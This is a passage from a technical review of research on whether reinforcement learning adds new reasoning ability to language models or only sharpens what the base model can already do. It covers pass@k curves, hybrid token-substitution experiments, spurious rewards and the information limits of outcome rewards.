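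Coverage didn't always fall. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same problems, and three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) finished with a pass@256 that matched or slightly exceeded the base model's. On MATH500, all six finished slightly above the base model's 96.2%, although there was little room to move in either direction.

The curves may cross because RL makes a model's answers less varied, so extra attempts help less. Yue and colleagues raised the RL model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. This helped a little, but the RL model still fell behind at large $k$. Distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) lifted the whole curve above the base model's.

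### Could the base model have written the RL model's answers?

Yue and colleagues tested this with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a model. For an answer of $T$ tokens to problem $x$, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \pi(y \mid x)^{-1/T},$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of the whole answer, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

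For each of two AIME 2024 problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the 7B base model and 16 from its RL-trained version, then computed the base model's perplexity on every answer. The RL model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they resembled the answers the base model is most likely to write. Yue and colleagues concluded that the RL model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

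The evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it covers only two problems and perplexity is an average over tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains one decisive step that the base model would take one time in a million. That step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a step the base model was certain to take, so an answer it would almost never reach can still have a low perplexity. The lists of solved problems are better evidence, because a model that missed a decisive step would fail the problem.

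### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%, so high coverage on AIME doesn't necessarily show that a model can solve the problems.

Yue and colleagues reply that the curves also cross in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass every unit test, and on MATH500, whose answers include roots and fractions that are hard to guess. They also tried to remove the guessable AIME problems by having the 7B base model answer without any working and dropping each problem it got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. On the remaining 18 problems, the curves looked much the same.

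They then read the answers. Among those 18 problems, the base model solved seven of the hardest (those with an accuracy below 5%). One case was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one answer with sound reasoning. The RL model solved six such problems, four of them with sound reasoning at least once. In the GSM8K check described earlier, 24 of the base model's 25 rare successes passed, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. These samples are small, but they don't suggest that the base model was guessing more than the RL model.

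Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach a different conclusion by scoring the reasoning in every answer. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written working), replaces $c$ in the estimator with $d$, the number of attempts in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

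$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\binom{n-d}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RL-trained version, at up to 1,024 attempts. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they scored the reasoning as well as the answer, the RL model stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result matters more because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. RL made little difference on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model soon found correct solutions. It made no difference on Minerva, perhaps because DAPO had trained only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

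There were too many solutions to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to check each one several times. They report results under three rules, which count a solution as correct if at least one check passes, if most pass, or only if all pass. They also inspected some of the model's judgments on hard problems themselves.

A judge's mistakes can bias the comparison in either direction. If it wrongly accepts one flawed solution in a few hundred, the base model's coverage at $K$ = 1,024 will be too high. If it rejects terse but valid working, which is possible because its standard required solutions to be complete as well as accurate, coverage will be too low. The judge may also be more likely to approve solutions from a model trained to write long, careful ones. The AIME result is still good evidence that ordinary pass@k overstates base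 models' ability on problems with guessable answers, but it comes from one pair of models and one judge.

Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for the answer alone should improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, flawed reasoning does so with probability $\beta$, and the model reasons soundly with probability $p_c$. In a large GRPO group with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected advantages are

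$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.9, $\beta$ = 0.1 and $p_c$ = 0.2, the average advantage is +1.46 for sound reasoning and −0.36 for flawed reasoning. An individual answer that is correct by luck still gets a positive advantage, as in the first section, but flawed reasoning gets a negative advantage on average whenever $\alpha > \beta$. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail and that the result applies only to the training questions.

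In their own training run, the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those right answers still rested on flawed reasoning. Scoring the reasoning can therefore lower the apparent gain from RL as well as raise it.

### Larger budgets, on both sides

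Another objection is that these RL runs were too small. Wen and colleagues cite a suggestion by Liu and colleagues (2025), who trained for much longer, that earlier experiments were limited to a single domain and stopped before real exploration could begin. The 450-step run above partly answers this objection, because coverage fell as training continued, but it tested only one recipe on 2,000 problems. In a NeurIPS 2025 talk, Yue and colleagues reported a preliminary check on Magistral-medium, a model trained purely with RL that was then close to the frontier, and said their conclusion held there too. That model dates from June 2025, so the check doesn't establish whether the conclusion holds for the much larger RL runs of 2026.

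The number of samples from the base model matters just as much. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, an RL-trained model, reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling the starting model, which solved three of the four within 1,024 attempts and the last after 5,120. They published examples of correct reasoning for each problem.

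That reply counts against the claim that the starting model could not solve those problems, but "could" may include problems the model almost never solves. A user who has to wait for the 5,120th answer would reasonably say that the model can't do the problem. Without a checker, the user also can't tell the right answer from thousands of wrong ones. With a checker, such as thorough tests for a program, one success in 1,024 attempts can be useful if the attempts take little compute.

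Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's ability, not to measure its practical use. They answer the objection that even random typing would succeed eventually by saying that the size of the probability matters. With millions of samples, RL might find a right answer that turns up once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts, but it almost certainly won't find one that turns up once in 10 billion. This reply is sensible, and it makes pass@1024 a better guide to what further RL could learn from than to what the model can do for a user.

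Their claims also vary in strength, and their experiments support the weaker version. On their project page, they state that all the RL models' correct solutions already exist in the base model's distribution, which a finite number of samples can't show. Later on the page, they deny claiming that RL can't take reasoning beyond the base model, and say that larger models and more data might change the result. They also call RL useful in practice because it makes right answers more frequent.

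### Coverage that rises

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) found that coverage rose in some cases and fell in others. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, the latter already instruction-tuned, on 48,000 mathematics problems. A second Qwen run added 5,000 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and each step sampled 16 answers of up to 16,384 tokens to each of 512 questions. Each run therefore produced about 1.6 million rollouts, enough for roughly two passes over the mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer in mathematics and the fraction of ten tests passed in programming. For comparison, they trained both models with SFT on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B.

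To measure coverage, they sampled 1,024 answers to every test question at a temperature of 0.7. These are the results of RL on mathematics alone:

| Model | Benchmark | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@1024, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
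| Qwen3-14B | BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | MATH500 | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | AIME 2024 | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | AIME 2025 | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | BoxNet | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

In mathematics, RL usually raised accuracy and lowered coverage, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. But the coverage changes on AIME each come from only two problems. On AIME 2024, Qwen's coverage fell by 6.7 points because the RL model never solved two problems that the base model had solved, one three times and the other once, in 1,024 attempts each. The base model's advantage on those problems was four correct answers out of 30,720 attempts. On AIME 2025, where coverage rose, the RL model solved one of the two problems only once. A paired test gives $p$ = 0.5 for each change, so neither is distinguishable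 from chance.

The changes are larger on BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must work out how to move coloured boxes to their targets. Qwen's coverage rose from 34 to 51 of the 100 questions, and its accuracy more than doubled. Gemma kept all 16 questions it had solved before and added 14, a gain that would be very unlikely by chance ($p$ is about 0.0001 on the same kind of test). Yet its accuracy fell, because it became less reliable on the original 16. On one of the new questions, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749. Cheng and colleagues compare two of its answers to that question. Both were in the required format, but the old plan delivered one box and the new one delivered all three.

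Neither model was trained on BoxNet during RL, so the gain must have carried over from something learned on the mathematics problems. That might be better planning, or something simpler such as reading all the conditions before answering. Testing the model from before RL with a good prompt could show how much of the gain comes from such simpler habits.

The training data also affected whether RL raised or lowered the number of problems solved. On CodeContests, a set of 377 programming problems, Qwen's mathematics run raised the number from 238 to 240, while the run that included programming lowered it to 228. That second run gained 12 problems and lost 22, even though accuracy rose from 19.7% to 31.6%. The base model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once with an efficient program that sorted the numbers first. After RL, every program the model wrote for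 that problem ran out of time. Losing a problem that the base model solved this often is more serious than an AIME problem going from one success to none.

### What a curve can establish

A pass@k curve is evidence only about the numbers of attempts it covers. If the RL model leads at $k=1$ but the base model catches up by $k=64$, training mostly improved reliability, because the base model can solve about as many problems when given 64 attempts and a way to check them. That improvement may still be very valuable, since most users want one good answer and can't check 64. If the RL model leads at every measured $k$, it has also gained coverage, at least up to the largest $k$ measured.

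Higher coverage doesn't prove that the model learned a new method. Suppose RL raises the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 1%. Its pass@1024 then rises from about 10% to nearly 100%, even though the base model could already solve the problem about once in 10,000 attempts. This is sharpening, which means moving probability towards good outputs the model could already produce. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower coverage. Lower coverage is also ambiguous, because a model that fails all 1,024 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 0.3% (a one-sided 95% bound).

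When answers are easy to guess, we may learn almost nothing about a model's ability from scores at large $k$. GPQA-Diamond is a set of science questions with four options each, so random guessing would reach 99% by $k=16$. Qwen's base model scored 100% at $k$ = 1,024, against 97.5% after RL on mathematics. The RL model may have scored lower only because it was less likely to try all four options.

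The most useful value of $k$ depends on the decision. For a product that shows one answer, it is 1. For a system that can test its own outputs, it is the number of attempts the owner would pay for. For planning another RL run, it is the number of rollouts per question, because the starting model's pass@k is then the share of rollout groups that will contain at least one right answer. If the model's true success rate on the AceReason problem that took 5,120 attempts is one in 5,120, then with 16 rollouts per question, only about one group in 320 would contain a right answer.

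## Finding out what changed in the model's answers

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves but doesn't show how its answers changed. RL may have changed how answers begin, which method the model picks, or how well it carries the method out, and any of these could raise accuracy by the same amount. To tell these changes apart, researchers compare answers from the base and RL-trained models token by token or strategy by strategy. They also edit the base model's answers to see which changes affect accuracy.

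### Borrowing the RL model's tokens

We can compare the base model with its RL-trained version by giving both the same problem and the same partial answer, then checking whether their most probable next tokens match. Some differences may only be changes in wording, such as "maybe" instead of "perhaps". To test whether the differences affect accuracy, we can put the RL model's choices into the base model's answers and measure accuracy again.

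In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it with GRPO for 460 steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with no SFT beforehand. They then tested the base and trained models on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, sampling 16 answers of up to 8,192 tokens for each problem. RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

Call the base model's top choice at position $t$ $b_t$ and the RL model's $r_t$. The hybrid procedure writes

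$$y_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } b_t \ne r_t, \\ \text{a sample from the base model} & \text{if } b_t = r_t. \end{cases}$$

The RL model's token went in at about 4% of positions, and the hybrid scored 18.44%. The share of the RL gain it recovered is

$$R = \frac{18.44 - 10.00}{19.32 - 10.00} = 90.5\%,$$

with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, where Zhang and colleagues also tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and Llama-3.2-3B, the procedure recovered between 86% and 107%.

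The high recovery is partly expected, because if the base model always took its top choice instead of sampling, the hybrid would reproduce the RL model's own top-choice answer word for word. The 4% is more informative because it shows how rarely the RL model has to supply a token. That is still about 250 tokens in an average hybrid answer of 6,217, and each one changes the text that the base model continues from. The hybrid's answers were almost as long as the RL model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's.

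In one AIME 2025 problem, a replacement clearly mattered. The task is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into two lines, with 51 solutions on one and 67 on the other. The pair (0, 0) lies on both, so the answer is 117. The base model got it wrong in all 16 attempts, twice by answering 118. In one hybrid answer, the text had reached 118 and the base model's top choice was to start a new section, but the RL model's choice, "Wait", was used instead. The base model then wrote most of a check for overlapping solutions, found (0, 0), and subtracted one.

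In 38 successful hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. A typical answer had about 240 replacements, and the experiment doesn't show which of them were necessary.

### How much the opening explains

Every hybrid answer began with "Alright", the RL model's usual first word. The base model's top choice for the first word was usually "To" or "Assistant", and "Assistant" suggests it was about to continue the chat transcript instead of answering. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to begin with "Alright" and gave it no other help.

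| Change to the base model's answers | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Share of RL gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.00% | 30.00% | 0% |
| Begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35.00% | 35% |
| Begin with "Alright", then take the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% | 36.67% | 51% |
| Take the RL model's top choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.44% | 43.33% | 90.5% |
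| (RL model, for comparison) | 19.32% | 40.00% | 100% |

The opening word alone recovered 35% of the gain. After the same opening, the RL model's later choices added another 5.2 points (95% interval 3.1 to 7.6), more than half the gain. In the control in the third row, sampling less at the disputed positions achieved only part of this. The opening's effect is somewhat uncertain, because repeat runs of the unchanged base model ranged from about 8.2% to 10.26%, and extending the opening to "Alright, I" gave only 11.61%.

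Missing final answers explain little of this gain. About 12% of the base model's AIME responses never reached a final answer. If those had been right as often as the rest, the base model's accuracy would have been about 11.4%.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They took 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write and, with each one, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems. Without using an answer key, they then chose the opening whose final answers agreed most. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, "Alright" followed by a comma raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, also about the level of its RL version.

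The easier benchmark may explain some of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' 35%, but probably not all of it, since Qwen3-14B's cue also matched RL on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues allowed answers almost four times as long and trained their Qwen RL model for 300 steps on the MATH training set. The share of RL's gain that an opening achieves depends on the size of that gain, so an opening can match a light RL run and still fall well short of a heavier one.

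Wang and colleagues also tested why the cue works. In Olmo's mid-training, a late stage of next-token training on selected text, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces open with "okay". They replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mid-training data and retrained the model. Accuracy on MATH-500 for answers forced to begin with "Chicken" rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, about the same as for answers beginning with "Okay". This is strong evidence that the word works by association with a kind of document, much as one would expect from the persona account. The traces also mean that these "base" models had already been trained on many worked chains of reasoning before RL began.

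In Wang and colleagues' own RL runs, training raised the cue's probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Forcing the cue before any RL worked about as well as 100 steps of RL for Olmo and 50 for Qwen, and RL added little when the cue was already in place. None of the openings they tried was an effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B.

All of the improvement from an RL run could come from teaching the model to start its answers with a word like "Okay". Researchers can check this in minutes by starting the base model's answers with the RL model's most common opening and reporting that score next to the original baseline. Only the RL model's gain above that score needs another explanation.

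### Reflection before RL

Base models can already write reflective answers, although people often point to "Wait" and "let me check" as signs that RL has taught a model to reason. On AIME, Zhang and colleagues' base model wrote "Wait" only 0.3 times per answer, compared with about 5.7 times for their RL model. Yue and colleagues also describe long, reflective answers from their base models. Zhang and colleagues cite Gandhi and colleagues (2025) for evidence that base models already backtrack and verify, and Venhoff and colleagues (2025) for the view that RL mainly teaches a model when to use such behaviours.

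Adding the words indiscriminately doesn't help, as expected if their timing matters. When Zhang and colleagues made the base model write "Wait" whenever it began a new section straight after a formula, accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. Under another rule, which forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. Wang and colleagues found that inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled Olmo's accuracy, but inserting it in paragraphs three to six reduced accuracy below the level with no cue.

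Timing may not explain everything, though. The base model's uncertainty predicted very well where RL had changed the next-token probabilities most. Given one of those positions and one ordinary position, a small classifier using only the base model's probabilities ranked them correctly about 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that finding these positions is comparatively easy and choosing the right token there is hard. They didn't test Venhoff and colleagues' view directly. A direct test would keep only the RL model's reflective words, at the positions it chose, and compare them with a rule that applies equally often.

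Reflection can target a real error without correcting it. On a problem about a rhombus inscribed in a hyperbola, the RL model's "Wait" led the hybrid to generate text casting doubt on a false assumption, but the answer still relied on that assumption and was wrong. A rising count of reflective words during an RL run is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning. A report of that count should at least include the base model's count and some check that the reflection changes answers from wrong to right.

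### Sharpening without training

Perhaps RL just makes the model's most probable answers more probable. Power sampling, a method from Karan and Du (2025), tests this with no training. It aims to sample whole answers from

$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}.$$

Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ makes an answer that was twice as probable as another 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect on each token's probability, but the two methods can favour different answers. Suppose the first token is A with a probability of 60%, leading to six answers at 10% each, or B with a probability of 40%, leading to one answer. A temperature of 1/4 sharpens the choice of first token without regard to the answers that follow, so it gives A about 84% of the time. Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers, so it gives B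 about 98% of the time, because B's one answer is four times as probable as any of A's.

Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so the method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo: it repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable it is. Zhang and colleagues ran it with $\alpha = 4$ and the same length limit as before:

| Benchmark and base model | Ordinary sampling | Always the top token | Power sampling | RL model |
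| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.10% | 71.80% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 75.98% | 74.60% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.15% | 46.80% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 10.00% | 16.67% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 9.58% | 13.33% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 20.83% | 23.33% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

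Power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the RL gain on MATH-500. It brought no consistent improvement on AIME, where the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A repetitive answer can be very probable, since each repeat is easy to predict. Karan and Du reported results close to GRPO's on MATH-500, so the method may depend heavily on its settings. A longer limit might have helped on AIME.

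These results count against the idea that RL only amplifies the base model's most probable answers, but not against the broader idea that it selects among answers the model can already give. RL makes rewarded answers more probable, including ones that may have been rare, and a method that doesn't use rewards cannot identify those answers. Power sampling needs no answer key, so it can be used alongside low-temperature sampling as a baseline for an RL run. On AIME 2024, always choosing the most probable token raised the 4B base model's score by 6.7 points, although this result comes from only one answer to each of 30 problems.

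### Does the gain require less variety?

The hybrid also offers a way to ask whether RL's loss of coverage is the price of its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 answers per AIME problem from the base and RL models and 256 from the hybrid:

| Attempts | Base model | RL model | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.26% | 19.77% | 18.98% |
| 16 | 31.02% | 39.41% | 41.69% |
| 64 | 43.29% | 51.85% | 54.73% |
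| 256 | 61.64% | 61.40% | 67.50% |

The base model catches up with the RL model at 256 attempts, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The hybrid scores higher than both, leading the RL model by 6.1 points (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0), though the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero. Using the RL model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest matched the hybrid's pass@1 but reached only 61.45% at 256 attempts, so mixing whole answers was less effective there than mixing the models within an answer.

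The methods get the same number of attempts in this comparison, but not the same compute. The hybrid consults both models at every token, and its 256 answers per problem took about 1,012 GPU-hours. It is a diagnostic tool and a poor way to serve a model. Its final answers were also more varied than the RL model's, which makes a lucky guess on AIME more likely. Even so, the result suggests that RL had learned useful token choices that don't show up in its own pass@256, so a flat result at large $k$ doesn't prove that a run taught nothing useful.

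### Counting strategies

Two answers can use the same strategy in very different words. To compare strategies, Cheng and colleagues took 240 questions from six benchmarks and sampled 16 answers to each from both Qwen3-14B-Base and the version of it trained with RL on mathematics. A language model described the strategy in each answer, then grouped the descriptions for each question without being given the source model or whether the answer was correct. A second language model checked the labels. Simplifying a formula and searching every case counted as different strategies, but doing the same calculation by hand or in code did not.

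The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, eight of the base model's answers used binary search on a sorted list, six compared every pair, and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the RL model's answers used binary search.

Yet 487 of the 3,840 RL answers, or 12.7%, used a strategy that was absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one question, all 16 base model answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 RL answers used binary search. The base model could already use binary search, though, and had done so in half of its answers to the other question.

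Sixteen samples can also miss many of the base model's strategies. A strategy that the model uses 5% of the time will be absent from 16 answers 44% of the time. When a strategy is absent from all 16, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its share is still 17%. Suppose that on every question the base model uses one strategy 80% of the time and four others 5% each. Sixteen answers would then contain 3.24 strategies on average, the same number that Cheng and colleagues counted. If we sampled the same model again, about 8.8% of the new answers would use a strategy absent from the first batch. The real mix of strategies surely varies between questions, but we should compare the 12.7% with the rate from resampling the same model before counting it as evidence of novelty. An evaluation of an RL run should also include a second batch of base-model answers to make this comparison.

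### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues turn the distinction into a model with two stages. The language model first chooses a strategy $z$ for problem $x$, then writes an answer $y$ using it:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z).$$

If $R(x,z)$ is the chance that strategy $z$ leads to a right answer, and $\mathcal{M}(x)$ is the set of strategies that are valid for the problem, the overall chance of success is

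$$R(x) = \sum_{z \in \mathcal{M}(x)} \pi(z \mid x)\, R(x,z).$$

Accuracy can therefore rise because the model chooses better methods or because it carries out its methods better. The formula resembles the one for the mixture of personas, except that the choice is between methods.

Their main result describes where the choice ends up after a long run with a vanishingly small KL penalty. Let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be the strategies with the most support from the training problems, where problems similar to $x$ count for more. Under the model's assumptions, RL keeps those strategies in their original proportions and drops the rest:

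$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(z \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(z \mid x)}{\sum_{z' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \pi_0(z' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } z \in \mathcal{S}(x).$$

Suppose a base model tries exhaustive search 50% of the time, sorting 30% and a formula 20%, and only sorting is fast enough for a new problem. If its sorting programs work 90% of the time, it succeeds on 27% of attempts. RL on problems that favour sorting and the formula would raise sorting's share to 60% and success to 54%. If the training problems favoured search and the formula instead, the model would stop using sorting and its success would fall to zero. Both changes come from how often the model chooses sorting, not from learning a new strategy or getting better at using one.

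Whether RL only selects among existing strategies has to be measured, because the mathematics assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that the most successful patterns become more common after RL, while on some tasks each pattern's success rate stays about the same, as we would expect from pure selection. But one of its comparisons is between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a SimpleRLZoo model, whose RL training started from the pretrained model rather than the Instruct version. The differences between these two models therefore can't be attributed to RL alone. Isolating the effect of RL requires comparing the trained model with the exact checkpoint from which its RL started.

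### Rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report the most awkward result for anyone who ran RL without a control. In *Spurious Rewards*, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
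| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards decided by a coin flip contain no information about mathematics, and without clipping they shouldn't move the model in any particular direction on average, for the same reason that subtracting a constant baseline doesn't. In the current version of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping, which stops pushing a token's probability once it has changed by more than a set proportion, often 20%. A token with a probability of 0.05 stops rising at 0.06 and stops falling at 0.04. A token with a probability of 0.9 stops falling at 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, and a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits how far likely tokens can fall but not how far they can rise, so under random rewards the model drifts towards what it already tended to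 do.

For Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit was writing Python code in its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. By the two-stage formula, a 65% share gives an expected accuracy of 49.4%, which matches the model's starting score. Raising the share to 90% at the same success rates gives 57.6%, and even a share of 100% gives only 60.9%. Random rewards took the model to about 70.8%, so at least about ten points must have come from something else.

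Some of the improvement from RL may come from better-formatted answers. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found repetition in as many as 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 answers, compared with about 2% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. It attributes much of the gain from one-example RL to fixing such format problems, but reports a further gain that neither a format reward nor examples in the prompt could easily match.

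Memorization is another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that MATH-500 problems had leaked into Qwen's training data, and reports that on newly generated calculation problems, correct rewards brought steady improvement and random ones did not. Shao and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the model's training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

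Leakage is probably not the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen et al., 2026) argues that spurious rewards can help even without contamination. It also finds that clipping makes outputs more deterministic but that this alone doesn't improve performance, which fits the weak results from power sampling. The effect also occurs outside Qwen. Spurious rewards usually failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 in Shao and colleagues' tests, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they worked for a Llama model on two kinds of task and not on others.

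These 2025 experiments used models that are now old, so the exact gains will not carry over to newer ones, but the same control is still useful. A team can train a second copy on the same prompts for the same number of steps with random rewards, and count only the difference between the two copies as the contribution of the real reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that difference was 7.7 points of a 29.1-point gain. If a second run would take too much compute, trying more prompts on the base model can reveal part of the gain that does not come from the real reward. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues describe a prompt with no useful content that improved the same model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% without any training.

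## Supplying knowledge the model lacks

Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math because training amplified useful behaviors the model already had. Training cannot amplify knowledge of a fact the model has never seen. But a model can also answer a factual question incorrectly for other reasons, which require different methods.

Suppose a company's assistant gets three questions wrong. The first is about how much notice the staff handbook requires before leave, and the handbook was not in the training data. The second is about the capital of Australia, and the model answers Sydney, although Canberra appeared as the capital many times in its training text. The third is about this morning's exchange rate.

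| Case | What suits it | How a wrong choice shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never learned (the notice period) | Next-token training on text that contains the fact | Under RL, the reward stays near zero, or rises only where a guess can succeed |
| Stored but not recalled (Canberra) | Reasoning before answering, or RL | Under SFT on questions and answers, accuracy rises on the training questions and barely moves on others |
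| Can be looked up (the exchange rate) | A search tool, or the source in the prompt | After training on the fact, the model keeps giving the old value |

Some facts fit more than one row. For example, a short handbook could go into the prompt. RL can also train a model to search, but the model then learns only how to search, and the facts come from the search results.

To tell the first two cases apart, the owner can sample a hundred or more answers, with and without reasoning. If "Canberra" appears in ten of them, the model has very probably stored it. If it never appears, the model may still have stored it, but too weakly to produce it in that many samples.

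### At most one bit per rollout

RL is a poor way to supply missing facts because a right-or-wrong reward conveys so little. If a rollout succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in its result, measured in bits, is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The average information from a rollout's pass-or-fail result peaks at 1 bit when the success probability $p$ is 50%. It is 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens on average once in a hundred rollouts, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits.

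A cleverer update rule can't get round this limit within policy gradients, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows. Let $R$ be the unknown rule that decides which answers earn a reward. The update from one rollout is $G = S \cdot A$, where $S = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ and $A$ is the advantage. The model writes its answer before anything scores it, so $S$ contains nothing about $R$ that earlier training had not already passed on. Any new information has to come through $A$:

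$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le I(A; R \mid S, \text{history}) \le H(A).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. With a right-or-wrong reward and a fixed baseline, $A$ takes two values, so $H(A)$ is at most 1 bit. GRPO's advantages depend on the whole group, but the verdicts on a group of eight rollouts carry at most eight bits in total. If every rollout is certain to fail, $H(A)$ is zero.

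Text carries far more information than the outcome of a rollout. Thinking Machines Lab puts the usual loss of a language model at around 1 bit per token. On that assumption, 10,000 tokens of text contain 10,000 bits, while the success or failure of a 10,000-token rollout provides at most one. If only 1% of rollouts succeed, the text provides about 124,000 times as many bits as a rollout does on average. Patel expresses this as bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Long rollouts reduce the first factor, and rare successes reduce the second.

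The assumption overstates how much useful information text contains, because it counts every bit needed to memorise the exact wording, much of which is useless.

### Ord's argument, and what a few bits can do

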